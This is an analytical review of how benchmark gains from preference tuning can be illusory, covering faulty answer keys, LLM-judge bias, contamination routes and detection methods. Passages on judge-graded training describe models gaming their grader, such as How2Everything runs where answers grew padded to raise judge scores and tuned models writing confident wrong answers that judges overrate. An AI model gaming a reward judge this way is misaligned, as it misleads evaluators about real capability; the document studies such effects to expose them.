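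### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions cannot be answered as written. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found MedQA questions that rely on a photograph or a summary missing from the dataset. Another question, about blade angles in dentistry, has only the letters A to D as its options.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, meaning that a question is unclear, has no right option or several, or has the wrong answer in the key. The rate varies greatly by subject.

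| MMLU subject | Faulty questions out of 100 | Of these, wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 |
| Human aging | 12 | 0 |
| College medicine | 4 | 1 |
| College biology | 2 | 1 |
| Anatomy | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 |

The last six subjects make up the *UltraMedical* average. Weighted by subject size, about 1.5% of their questions are faulty, so bad answer keys explain very little of the gains there. Faulty questions have more effect on an average that includes virology. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on virology and ranked 16th, but it scored 93% and tied for first when Gema and colleagues left out the faulty questions.

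The evidence on MedQA is harder to interpret. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gave two clinicians 319 MedQA questions without the key, 80% of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to that key. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and on 97 questions neither reached the key's answer. In these cases the key may be wrong, the question may be hard, or the clinicians may have followed UK practice where the exam assumes US practice. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), US primary care physicians relabelled the MedQA test set, which at least avoids the mismatch between UK and US practice.

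In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for exam practice. On 107 questions, no model's answer matched the key, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve, then audited the keys of 612 questions. Its objection to a key counted only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, also rejected that key.

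Answer keys remained flagged for 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four strongest models disagreed, and none of 60 that every model solved. Only 22 of the flagged keys were plainly wrong. Most of the other flagged questions were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. No clinician has confirmed the flags, and one language model may well make the same mistakes as others.

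Dropping all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. This is reassuring for a comparison of twelve quite different models, but less so for a small gain from DPO. Such a gain depends only on questions where one model is marked right and the other wrong, and about 13% of the questions that divided the strongest models had a doubtful key.

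### What a wrong key does to a gain

If key errors have nothing to do with training, they mostly shrink a real gain. Suppose a share $e$ of four-option questions have a wrong key, and a model that answers such a question wrongly picks the keyed option a third of the time. For a model that is truly right on a share $a$ of questions,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + \frac{e(1-a)}{3}, \qquad \text{measured gain} = \Big(1-\frac{4e}{3}\Big)\times\text{real gain}$$

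With 5% wrong keys, a real gain of 5 points shows up as 4.7. With the 33% in virology, it shows up as 2.8.

Errors in the answer key are more troublesome when a model can learn them in training. In a benchmark of 1,000 medical questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, the starting model might give the keyed answer on 5 of the 50 by luck. If the tuned model has learned the source's mistakes and gives the keyed answer on 30, its score rises by 2.5 points even though its medical answers have become less accurate.

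A model can learn only mistakes that recur in its training data, such as an outdated guideline or a labelling habit. PubMedQA's labels may reflect such a habit. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models missed the same 42 of its 500 test questions, and many of these depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". A model that learned the annotators' convention from the training questions would score higher without reading abstracts any better. A model cannot learn a one-off typing error in the test key unless the test question has leaked into its training data. Gema and colleagues suspect such leaks in law, where some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Most of the faulty law questions have more than one right answer, though, so a model could match the key without having seen it.

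Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, measured both effects on a test with a much worse key. MedCalc-Bench questions require calculating a medical score, such as a stroke risk score, from a patient's notes. To produce the key, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes and scripts calculated the scores. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another a script counted one value twice.

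Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the scores five times with search and code tools, and kept answers on which the runs largely agreed. At least 27% of the original test labels appear wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the old labels in 10. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones.

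They also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, one rewarded by the old labels and the other by the new. Both copies began at 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new ones averaged 51.9%. The experiment used reinforcement learning on a single model and tested it on cases chosen because the labels disagreed, so the 13.5-point difference doesn't show how large the effect would be in DPO. But the same problem can easily arise there, because when a team builds preference pairs from an answer key, as in *MedLLM*, every error in the key makes a wrong option the chosen answer.

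### Grading free-text answers

Removing the answer options makes a medical exam much harder. On the three benchmarks where this is possible, the average score of the twelve models in *From Small to Large* fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two medically specialised models fell furthest, by 37.6 and 40.0 points, so a gain on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open ones. But open questions require a way to decide whether a free-text answer is right, and there are four common ones.

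| Method | What the grader works from | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reference answer as a string | Rejects "heart attack" when the key has "myocardial infarction" |
| Answer matching | The question and the reference answer, compared for meaning by a language model | Accepts vague answers, or several answers at once |
| Rubric | A list of points that a good answer must include or avoid | Gives credit for mentioning a point, whatever else the answer contains |
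| Judging without a reference | The question and the response only | Accepts a plausible wrong answer |

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested answer matching and judging without a reference, along with several multiple-choice formats, against a known standard. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

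$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two graders agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given the share of answers they accept. If both accept 60% of answers, they would agree on 52% by chance, so agreement on 95% gives a π of about 0.90.

The first test used hard competition mathematics, where a program can check free-form answers reliably. Answer matching reached a π of 0.97 with a 1.7-billion-parameter matcher and 0.98 with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it graded without the reference answer. Multiple choice versions of the same questions scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. Another format, in which a model had to accept or reject each option separately, gave almost the same accuracy as matching, about 50% against 52%. Its π was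 only 0.43, so a grader can get the total nearly right while marking many individual questions wrongly.

To test grading on expert questions, people graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and 800 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent matchers, which compare a response with a reference answer, agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and even a 4-billion-parameter matcher came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of its errors, the strongest of them accepted a wrong answer.

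These results apply to questions with one specific answer. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions because they made little sense without their options or had several right answers, and the remaining questions skew towards science and mathematics. The human graders compared responses with the reference answer, so the study did not measure errors in the answer key. It also did not test models trained to score well with the matcher.

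Nananukul and Kejriwal give more recent figures for medicine, using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge that was given the reference answer. An outside expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. The judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. Exact match would have been much too strict, since the accepted answers contained on average only 71% of the key's wording, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

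### How a judge can create a gain

Even 98% average agreement is not enough for comparing two models, because the judge may be more lenient with one than the other. Suppose two models each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both. If it also accepts 5% of the first model's wrong answers and 20% of the second's, it will score the models at 59% and 65%.

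| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Measured accuracy | 59% | 65% |
| Verdicts that are right | 95% | 89% |

The second model gains 6 points even though its answers are no better. Across both models, 92% of the judge's verdicts are correct, and a paper could report that figure as evidence that the judge is reliable.

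If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong answers from both models, the measured gain would be a quarter smaller than the real one, because the judge would accept correct answers only 75 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Equal leniency therefore understates progress but doesn't create a false gain, which happens only if the judge is more lenient towards the tuned model.

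Preference training could easily produce that difference. If the chosen answers in the pairs are longer, more detailed or more confident than the rejected ones, the tuned model will write that way even when it is wrong. Longer answers can list more alternatives, so they are more likely to include the reference answer. A judge may also be less likely to mark an answer wrong if it sounds confident.

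The same model, or a closely related one, may also have labelled the training pairs and graded the test. If the annotator overrates wrong answers that cite a plausible guideline, those answers become the chosen ones, the tuned model learns to write them, and the judge overrates them again at test time. GPT-4 ranked the training answers in *UltraMedical*, but the exam scores were based on answer keys, so this problem does not affect them.

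### A finance result that rests on a judge

Pavlyshenko and Bulka, in *Direct Preference Optimization Using Synthetic Data*, tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on financial tasks, first with SFT and then with DPO for question answering. The chosen answers came from the dataset, and GPT-4o wrote about 33,000 rejected ones by removing important information, adding irrelevant context or changing the tone. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.77 for the starting model, 4.67 for the SFT model and 4.89 for the DPO model.

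Pavlyshenko and Bulka describe this as a marked increase. The gain over the starting model is 0.12 points on a 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to 12 answers in 100 rising by one point, and the starting model already scored near the maximum. None of the three kinds of edit has to make an answer wrong, so the pairs train the model in completeness, focus and tone at least as much as in financial knowledge. All of these can raise the score. The judge also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the rejected answers.

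The paper doesn't report a human check of the scores, the share of answers that were correct, or a confidence interval. The DPO model may well give better answers, but readers can't tell from the scores whether more of them are correct.

### How2Everything's checks

These problems don't justify dismissing every judged gain. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models against a judge and then tested several reasons to distrust the result. The models write the steps of a practical procedure, such as selling a share of a jointly owned flat. The judge compares the steps with a reference taken from the web and looks for any failure serious enough to defeat the goal. One answer about the flat omitted the 30-day wait that gives the co-owners a chance to buy.

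The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's verdicts. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5. Individual annotators agreed with the others on 85% to 88%. GRPO training used this judge for part of the reward, which created a direct incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. That incentive is weaker in DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

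In early runs without a length penalty, the 8B model's answers grew to 1.53 times the length of the references and its score reached 67.0. With the penalty, length stayed level and the score was 48.6. The 4B model scored 54.4 without the penalty and 43.5 with it. Some of the longer answers may have been better, but Chang and colleagues had already found that padding a procedure could raise its score.

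They then had other judges score the answers from the length-controlled runs.

| Model | Judge used in training | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 → 43.5 | 27.1 → 36.3 | 15.7 → 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 → 48.6 | 32.6 → 41.4 | 20.1 → 28.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.3 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 31.7 | 13.5 → 20.3 |

The gains remain when Gemini is the judge, though most are smaller. Gemini's verdicts are better evidence than GPT-5's because the judge used in training had learned from GPT-5. Gemini is also much stricter, which may partly explain why most gains are smaller in points.

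To test whether the model was only learning a format, Chang and colleagues applied the same training to earlier checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points at a checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points at the end. A weak model can learn a format too, so this is fairly good evidence that the gain depends on what the model already knows. In a second test, training only on science procedures gave 9.4 of the 10.1 points gained by training on all 14 topics, and training only on food gave 5.6. This is less convincing, because a style that the judge scores highly would carry over between topics just as a general skill at planning steps would.

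To test the effect of memorisation, they took OLMo models from before this training and added the web pages behind some test items to their data, up to ten times each. The 7B model learned to predict the pages almost perfectly, but its score rose by at most 3.3 points. The 32B model's score rose by at most 6.1 points, nearly all of it after a single exposure. Training on a source page clearly helps a little, but memorising it adds almost nothing more.

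The whole 10-point gain could come from the judge passing more flawed procedures after training. In the human comparison, the judge passed about 81% of sound procedures and 20% of flawed ones. If those rates held for the 8B model before training, about 30% of its procedures were sound. If that share stayed the same after training but the judge passed 35% of flawed procedures instead of 20%, the pass rate would still rise by about 10 points. The outside judges make this explanation less likely, but they could share the same weakness. Human grades of procedures from before and after training would settle the question.

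### Validating the judge on each model's answers

A team should therefore check the judge separately on the starting model, the matched SFT control and the tuned model. For each one, it draws a random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected answers. Experts grade both without knowing the model or the verdict. If the judge accepts a share $M$ of a model's answers, and the experts find a share $p_{\text{acc}}$ of the accepted sample and $p_{\text{rej}}$ of the rejected sample to be correct, then

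$$\text{corrected accuracy} = M\,p_{\text{acc}} + (1-M)\,p_{\text{rej}}$$

In the worked example, 570 of the first model's 590 accepted answers are correct (96.6%), compared with 570 of the second's 650 (87.7%). Among the rejected answers, 30 of the first model's 410 and 30 of the second's 350 are correct. Both models therefore have 60% of their answers correct, and the apparent gain disappears. Checking about 200 accepted answers per model would show fairly clearly that the share of correct answers among them differs. A check like the one in *From Small to Large*, with 25 accepted answers spread over twelve models, would be too small to show this.

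The team can take some precautions without experts. It can have a model rewrite answers already known to be wrong, making them longer and more confident but keeping the same conclusion, and count how many more the judge accepts after the rewrite. It can use a second judge from a model family that neither wrote nor ranked the training pairs. It can also ask every model for a short final answer and show the judge only that, which removes most of the influence of length and tone.

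The experts should also be free to reject the key. Their review is most useful on questions where the two models give different answers, including those where both are marked wrong, because correcting the key could make one of those answers right. The team can then report the gain with and without the doubtful questions.

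## How do test questions get into preference training, and can they be found?

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. It can distort scores even when the answer key is sound and the judge is careful. If the test questions are in the preference pairs, the tuned model has seen them and the starting model may not have, so the tuned model's higher score can look exactly like a gain from preference optimisation. A team can search its own pairs for test questions, though the usual search misses reworded ones. Detecting contamination from the model alone is much less reliable, and there is little evidence on how well it works after DPO.

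### Routes into the training data

Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate because the split exists for that purpose. Rahman and colleagues built their preference pairs from a training split. The model may learn the exam's style and common topics, which a paper should mention, but this is contamination only if the split also contains test questions or near-copies of them.

Test questions can reach a model by other routes, which differ in which models benefit.

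| Route | Example | Models that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A public preference collection includes test questions | TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback | Tuned model, and an SFT control trained on the same questions |
| A model writes training questions based on test questions | An exam case rewritten with a new patient, or recalled from memory | The same |
| A team selects text because it resembles the benchmark | The medical web text behind *MedLLM* | Every model trained from that text onwards |
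| The benchmark was in the pretraining data | A website that reprints exam questions | Starting model, control and tuned model |

Test questions that leaked into pretraining raise the scores of both models being compared, so much of their effect should cancel out when the gain is calculated. Some may remain, because DPO may make a model give the answers it already favoured more consistently, as in *UltraMedical*, and those answers could be memorised.

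A leak in the preference data does not cancel when the baseline is the starting model. It partly cancels against a matched SFT control.

### UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA

The best-known case is *UltraFeedback*, a widely used public collection. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built it from 63,967 instructions in six public datasets. Four models from a pool of 17 responded to each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the responses. To cover truthfulness, they included every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also used TruthfulQA's reference answers to help GPT-4 judge honesty. The labels on these questions therefore partly reflect the benchmark's own answer key, which makes the leak more serious than if only the questions had been included.

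Cui and colleagues checked for contamination against the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, the three chat benchmarks in their experiments, and removed the 48 samples that shared a run of 13 words with them. They said there were too many other benchmarks to check and advised researchers to compare the data with their own test sets before using it. The paper names TruthfulQA as a source, but a user who knew only that the collection had been "decontaminated" could easily have missed this.

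*Tülu 3* later found the overlap by searching for shared runs of eight tokens. Its own preference mixture also draws on UltraFeedback, but *SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) reports that only 0.61% of TruthfulQA, or about five of its 817 questions, overlaps with the version of that mixture used for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Tülu 3* must therefore have removed nearly all of the overlap.

It is harder to tell how much the leak helped the models trained on UltraFeedback. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with the same settings on five public preference collections. The table gives TruthfulQA scores for models trained on three of them.

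| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 54.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 56.8 | 54.5 |
| Code only | 56.2 | 52.1 |

UltraFeedback raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points, while a collection made up entirely of programming tasks raised it by 9.3. Even if the copy of UltraFeedback in this experiment still contained every TruthfulQA question, something other than leakage can raise the score more than UltraFeedback did. A higher score on a leaked benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the leak caused the increase.

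### How overlap matching works

Searches of this kind compare the wording of each test question with each training item. For a test question $q$, a training item $t$ and a minimum run length $n$,

$$\text{coverage}(q,t) = \frac{\text{words of } q \text{ in runs of at least } n \text{ words shared with } t}{\text{words in } q}$$

The Tülu 3 rule sets $n$ at eight and counts tokens instead of words. It flags a test question if a single training item covers more than half of the question. A benchmark's overlap rate is the share of its questions that the rule flags.

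Suppose the test set contains a shortened, 21-word version of the chlamydia question: "A 27-year-old man has had painful urination for three days after unprotected sex while travelling. What is the most likely cause?" The training items below are invented.

| Training item | Longest shared run | Coverage, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 27-year-old man has had painful urination for three days after a trip abroad. What is the most likely cause? | 11 words | 52% |
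| For three days, a man of 27 has felt burning when he urinates. He had sex without a condom on a recent trip. Which organism is responsible? | 3 words | 0% |
| Un homme de 27 ans souffre de brûlures urinaires depuis trois jours, après un rapport non protégé en voyage. Quel germe faut-il suspecter ? | none | 0% |

The eight-word rule barely flags the first item. A search for 13-word runs, like the one Cui and colleagues used, would miss it. Both methods miss the paraphrase and the French translation, although either would teach a model the answer just as well. This matters for preference data because language models write much of it, and a model asked to produce new exam questions from old ones will change the wording.

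The rule can also flag questions that were not leaked. "Which of the following is the most common cause of jaundice?" shares ten of its eleven words with the same question about anaemia. A 13-word search would miss even an exact copy of either question, because each has only eleven words. Such short questions are common in MedMCQA, so a team using that benchmark should read the matches rather than rely on the count.

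To catch paraphrases, a team can compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and read the training items closest to each test question. Multilingual embeddings can catch translations too. Deciding what counts as a leak is difficult, because two different questions about chlamydia will have similar embeddings, and a training set for a medical exam ought to contain questions on the same diseases as the test.

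### Overlap in the Tülu 3 data

Ai2, which developed Tülu 3, says it removed any training set that overlapped with more than 2% of its evaluation suite. Alrashed's figures show that small overlaps remain in the finished mixtures.

| Benchmark | SFT mixture | Preference mixture (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 7.21% | 2.72% |
| AlpacaEval | 1.37% | 1.24% |
| MMLU | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| TruthfulQA | 1.47% | 0.61% |
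| MMLU-Pro | 0.93% | 0.36% |
| GSM8K | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| GPQA | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and works, has more than 2% overlap with both mixtures. Several training sets that each passed the check could together produce this overlap. PopQA's questions also come from templates, so some matches may be different questions that share the same wording apart from a name.

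Alrashed's claim that the resulting model has "verifiably no contamination" is too strong given these figures, but the rates are low. On MMLU, 0.69% is about 97 questions. Even if the starting model got all of them wrong and the tuned model got all of them right, these questions would add only 0.7 points to the score. But the rate could be higher in MMLU's medical subjects, and Alrashed's list does not include MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA. Anyone who adds Tülu 3 data to a medical preference set should run the search again for those tests.

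### Cleaner data with higher scores

Removing training prompts that overlap with the test does not always lower the score. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must score the better of two answers higher. RewardBench's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test.

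Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a collection generated by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a question to follow it. The maintainers suspected that Llama had trained on some of the test prompts and was reproducing them. If so, test questions had reached a preference collection without anyone copying them. Questions from a well-known medical exam could get in the same way.

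Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000 pairs, and retrained both models. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. The paper's text describes an improvement in every category except ordinary chat, but its table also shows that the larger model fell 1.5 points on difficult chat questions. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

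The rise may not be due to cleaning alone, because retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop. Still, the overlap evidently gave no large advantage. The search compared only prompts, and a training pair can share a prompt with RewardBench but have different answers or the opposite preference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences.

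The result is good evidence that an overlap count alone does not show that scores are inflated. It applies only partly to question answering, because a medical exam question usually has one right answer. A leaked question whose chosen response is correct would therefore help a model more directly than a shared chat prompt would.

### Selecting text that resembles the test

*MedLLM* raises a subtler problem, in its medical pretraining text rather than its preference pairs. Rahman and colleagues split a general web corpus into 2 million chunks of about 1,000 words each. They embedded the chunks and up to 20,000 question-answer pairs from each of MedMCQA, MedQA and PubMedQA. For each benchmark, they scored every chunk by its average similarity to the five closest pairs and kept the top half.

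Selection like this could favour pages that reprint test questions or state the facts that answer them. The risk is lower if the reference questions came from the training split. The MedQA questions probably did, since the paper used 10,178, exactly the size of that split.

Rahman and colleagues checked for overlap with the benchmarks in two ways. They compared hashes, short codes computed from a whole text, and found no exact matches. This is not very informative, because a 1,000-word chunk would have a different hash from a short exam question even if it contained the question word for word. They also searched for shared runs of 20 words, which is more useful but cannot catch questions shorter than that. This search flagged 22 chunks, but when they read these, they found only common biomedical phrases.

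It is also unclear how much text they checked. They report that the three selections barely overlapped and merged into 3 million chunks, but the pool contained only 2 million. They also say the 22 flagged chunks are 0.0018% of the total, which would be about 1.2 million.

Their main argument against leakage is that leaked answers in the selected text should have raised scores on all three reference benchmarks. Instead, scores on MedMCQA and MedQA stayed close to chance, and most of the gain was on PubMedQA, where the answer can be worked out from the abstract in the question. Their own comparison of SFT models with and without the medical text does not fit this argument well.

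| Test | Used to select text? | Without medical text | With medical text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | yes | 55.0 | 57.9 | +2.9 |
| MedMCQA | yes | 32.8 | 33.9 | +1.1 |
| MedQA | yes | 25.8 | 26.6 | +0.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | no | 31.1 | 29.7 | −1.4 |

Scores rose on all three reference benchmarks and fell on the only other one, which is the pattern Rahman and colleagues say leakage would produce. This is not good evidence of leakage, because the changes are small compared with the variation between training runs, and text in the style of a benchmark could raise scores without containing any answers. Whether leakage occurred matters less for the gain from DPO, because the SFT and DPO models share the same medical pretraining.

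### Detecting a leak from the model

Outsiders often cannot search the training data because the developer has not released it. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists overlaps between benchmarks and several open pretraining corpora, but this does not help when a model's corpus is private. Outsiders can instead look for signs of memorisation in the model itself.

Most detectors rely on likelihood. Pretraining and SFT directly raise the probability of the training text, so an unusually probable text may have been in the training data. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that a memorised text has few tokens with very low probability.

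Reinforcement learning weakens this signal because it rewards any response that reaches the right answer and does not train the model to reproduce a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested how much the signal weakens. They put half the problems from two mathematics competitions into a reinforcement-learning run and held back the other half, and used two sets of logic puzzles in a similar way. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random leaked question above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Perplexity averaged 0.51 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.53 on another, while Min-K% averaged 0.49 and 0.42.

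Their own method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave a line of reasoning once it has found it.

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. It then receives the question again with its first answer and a request for a different approach.
3. For each token of both answers, the detector computes the entropy $H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that point. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next.
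4. It compares the two sequences of entropies, $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, with zeros added to the shorter one, and the fraction lowers the score if the answers differ in length. A high score suggests that the model returned to the same path, which Tao and colleagues interpret as a sign that training rewarded it on this question.

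Self-Critique averaged 0.70 and 0.64 on the same two models, which is better than the likelihood methods but far from reliable. The samples were also small, with only 15 leaked and 15 clean problems from each competition. The method needs the probabilities of at least the top few tokens, and answers long enough to contain a reasoning path. If a medical model replied with a single letter, the method would have nothing to compare.

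Self-Critique is less accurate when test questions have also leaked into pretraining. In a separate test on GSM8K, it scored 0.59 on all the questions, 0.88 on the tenth with the weakest signs of pretraining leakage, and 0.54 on a random tenth. Old public exams such as MedQA may therefore be among the harder cases.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, test whether a model has memorised a question by examining its hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer. They generate similar questions, blank out key information in these and the suspect question, and record how the hidden states change. If the suspect question was memorised, they expect blanking to shift its hidden states further than those of the similar questions, and rewording the blanked version to change them less. They also expect the direction of the shift to match that of the similar questions to an unusual degree,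 whether high or low. LaRA measures each of these effects relative to questions known to be clean and averages the results over all layers.

The table compares AUCs from both papers. The last row is discussed below.

| Trained model | Perplexity | Self-Critique | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, four test sets | 0.51 | 0.70 | |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, four test sets | 0.53 | 0.64 | |
| Eurus-2-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
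| LIMR | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3.1 7B, trained on mathematics | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 0.45 | 0.62 | |

LaRA did well on LIMR but barely better than guessing on Olmo. Self-Critique did worse than guessing on both. Perplexity did fairly well on two of these models, although it was useless in the experiments by Tao and colleagues.

One reason may be the choice of questions. Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from each model's training set with 30 from a 2026 competition. A detector could separate the two groups by their style, or because the older problems were more likely to have been in the pretraining data, without detecting any effect of reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem in the competition tests by splitting each competition in half. When Gwak and colleagues trained on the leaked problems for two more passes, LaRA's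 AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on Eurus, as expected if it were detecting the training, but on LIMR it fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.81.

LaRA also needs a supply of clean questions and access to the model's hidden states, so it cannot check a model available only through a company's interface.

### Tests on DPO-trained models

In an appendix, Tao and colleagues report testing Self-Critique on Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.53 for Min-K% and 0.45 for perplexity. Gwak and colleagues tested LaRA only on models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so their results provide little evidence about how it performs after DPO.

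An AUC of 0.62 is too low to identify individual questions. If the scores of leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions will catch about 11% of leaked ones. If 100 questions in the MedQA test set had leaked, it would flag about 11 of them and 59 clean ones.

In principle, DPO should leave more evidence of test questions in its training data than RLVR, because it trains on fixed texts. A widening of the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers since the starting model is a more promising sign than low perplexity, because DPO can make even the chosen answer less probable.

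*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) takes a related approach with PREMIA, a reference-model-based detector designed for preference data. The paper compares DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, and argues on theoretical grounds that DPO tends to overfit its preference data more. If so, leaks in DPO data may be both easier to detect and more harmful to the benchmark. But PREMIA is meant to estimate the most an attacker could learn, and someone auditing a medical model would have the exam question and its key, but usually not the two responses in the training pair.

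None of these experiments used medical, legal or financial exams, and a low detection score on such an exam would not show that a model had never been trained on its questions. The team that trained the model can check much more reliably by searching the preference pairs directly, and others can do the same if the team publishes them.

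## Does the gain hold on questions the model has not seen?

Finding test questions in the training data does not show how much of a gain they explain. Leakage can also inflate a gain when the preference pairs contain no test questions, because a model can memorise answers in pretraining and start using them only after fine-tuning. In one controlled experiment, fine-tuning on clean data revealed more than 2 points of hidden score inflation in most cases, compared with the 1.4 points that DPO added in *UltraMedical*. Even without leakage, a gain may be limited to questions similar to those in training.

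### The change in inflation

Let $A(M)$ be a model's measured accuracy and $A^*(M)$ the accuracy it would have had if no test question had ever been in its training data. The difference, $I(M) = A(M) - A^*(M)$, is the model's inflation. For a starting model $S$ and a tuned model $T$,

$$A(T) - A(S) = \underbrace{[A^*(T) - A^*(S)]}_{\text{true gain}} + \underbrace{[I(T) - I(S)]}_{\text{change in inflation}}$$

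In the invented cases below, the true gain is always 2 points.

| Case | Starting model: true score + inflation | Tuned model: true score + inflation | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use memorised answers equally | 60 + 4 | 62 + 4 | +2 |
| Tuning brings out answers memorised in pretraining | 60 + 0 | 62 + 3 | +5 |
| The preference pairs contain test questions | 60 + 0 | 62 + 6 | +8 |
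| Tuning makes memorised answers less likely | 60 + 4 | 62 + 1 | −1 |

If contamination inflates both models' scores equally, the inflation cancels when the scores are subtracted, so a contaminated benchmark can still measure a gain properly. Contamination is harder to spot when tuning makes the model more likely to produce benchmark answers it had memorised before tuning, because a search of the preference pairs finds nothing and the starting model's score looks normal.

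A matched SFT control helps only if SFT brings out as many memorised answers as preference training does. If SFT brings out more, the comparison understates the preference objective's effect.

### Clean training that brings out memorised answers

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, ran an experiment to estimate the inflation. They took four base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and made two versions of each by continuing pretraining on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test items from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. The clean version's data had none, so the difference between the two versions' scores estimates the inflation.

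The contaminated version's score jumped when the test items appeared in its training data, then fell back as training continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the two versions scored about the same. Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' training splits with either SFT or GRPO, using no test items, and the contaminated version again scored higher. It led by more than 2 points in every case they report except one (the smallest Qwen model after SFT, on GSM8K), and the largest lead was about 4 points. SFT usually produced a larger lead than GRPO.

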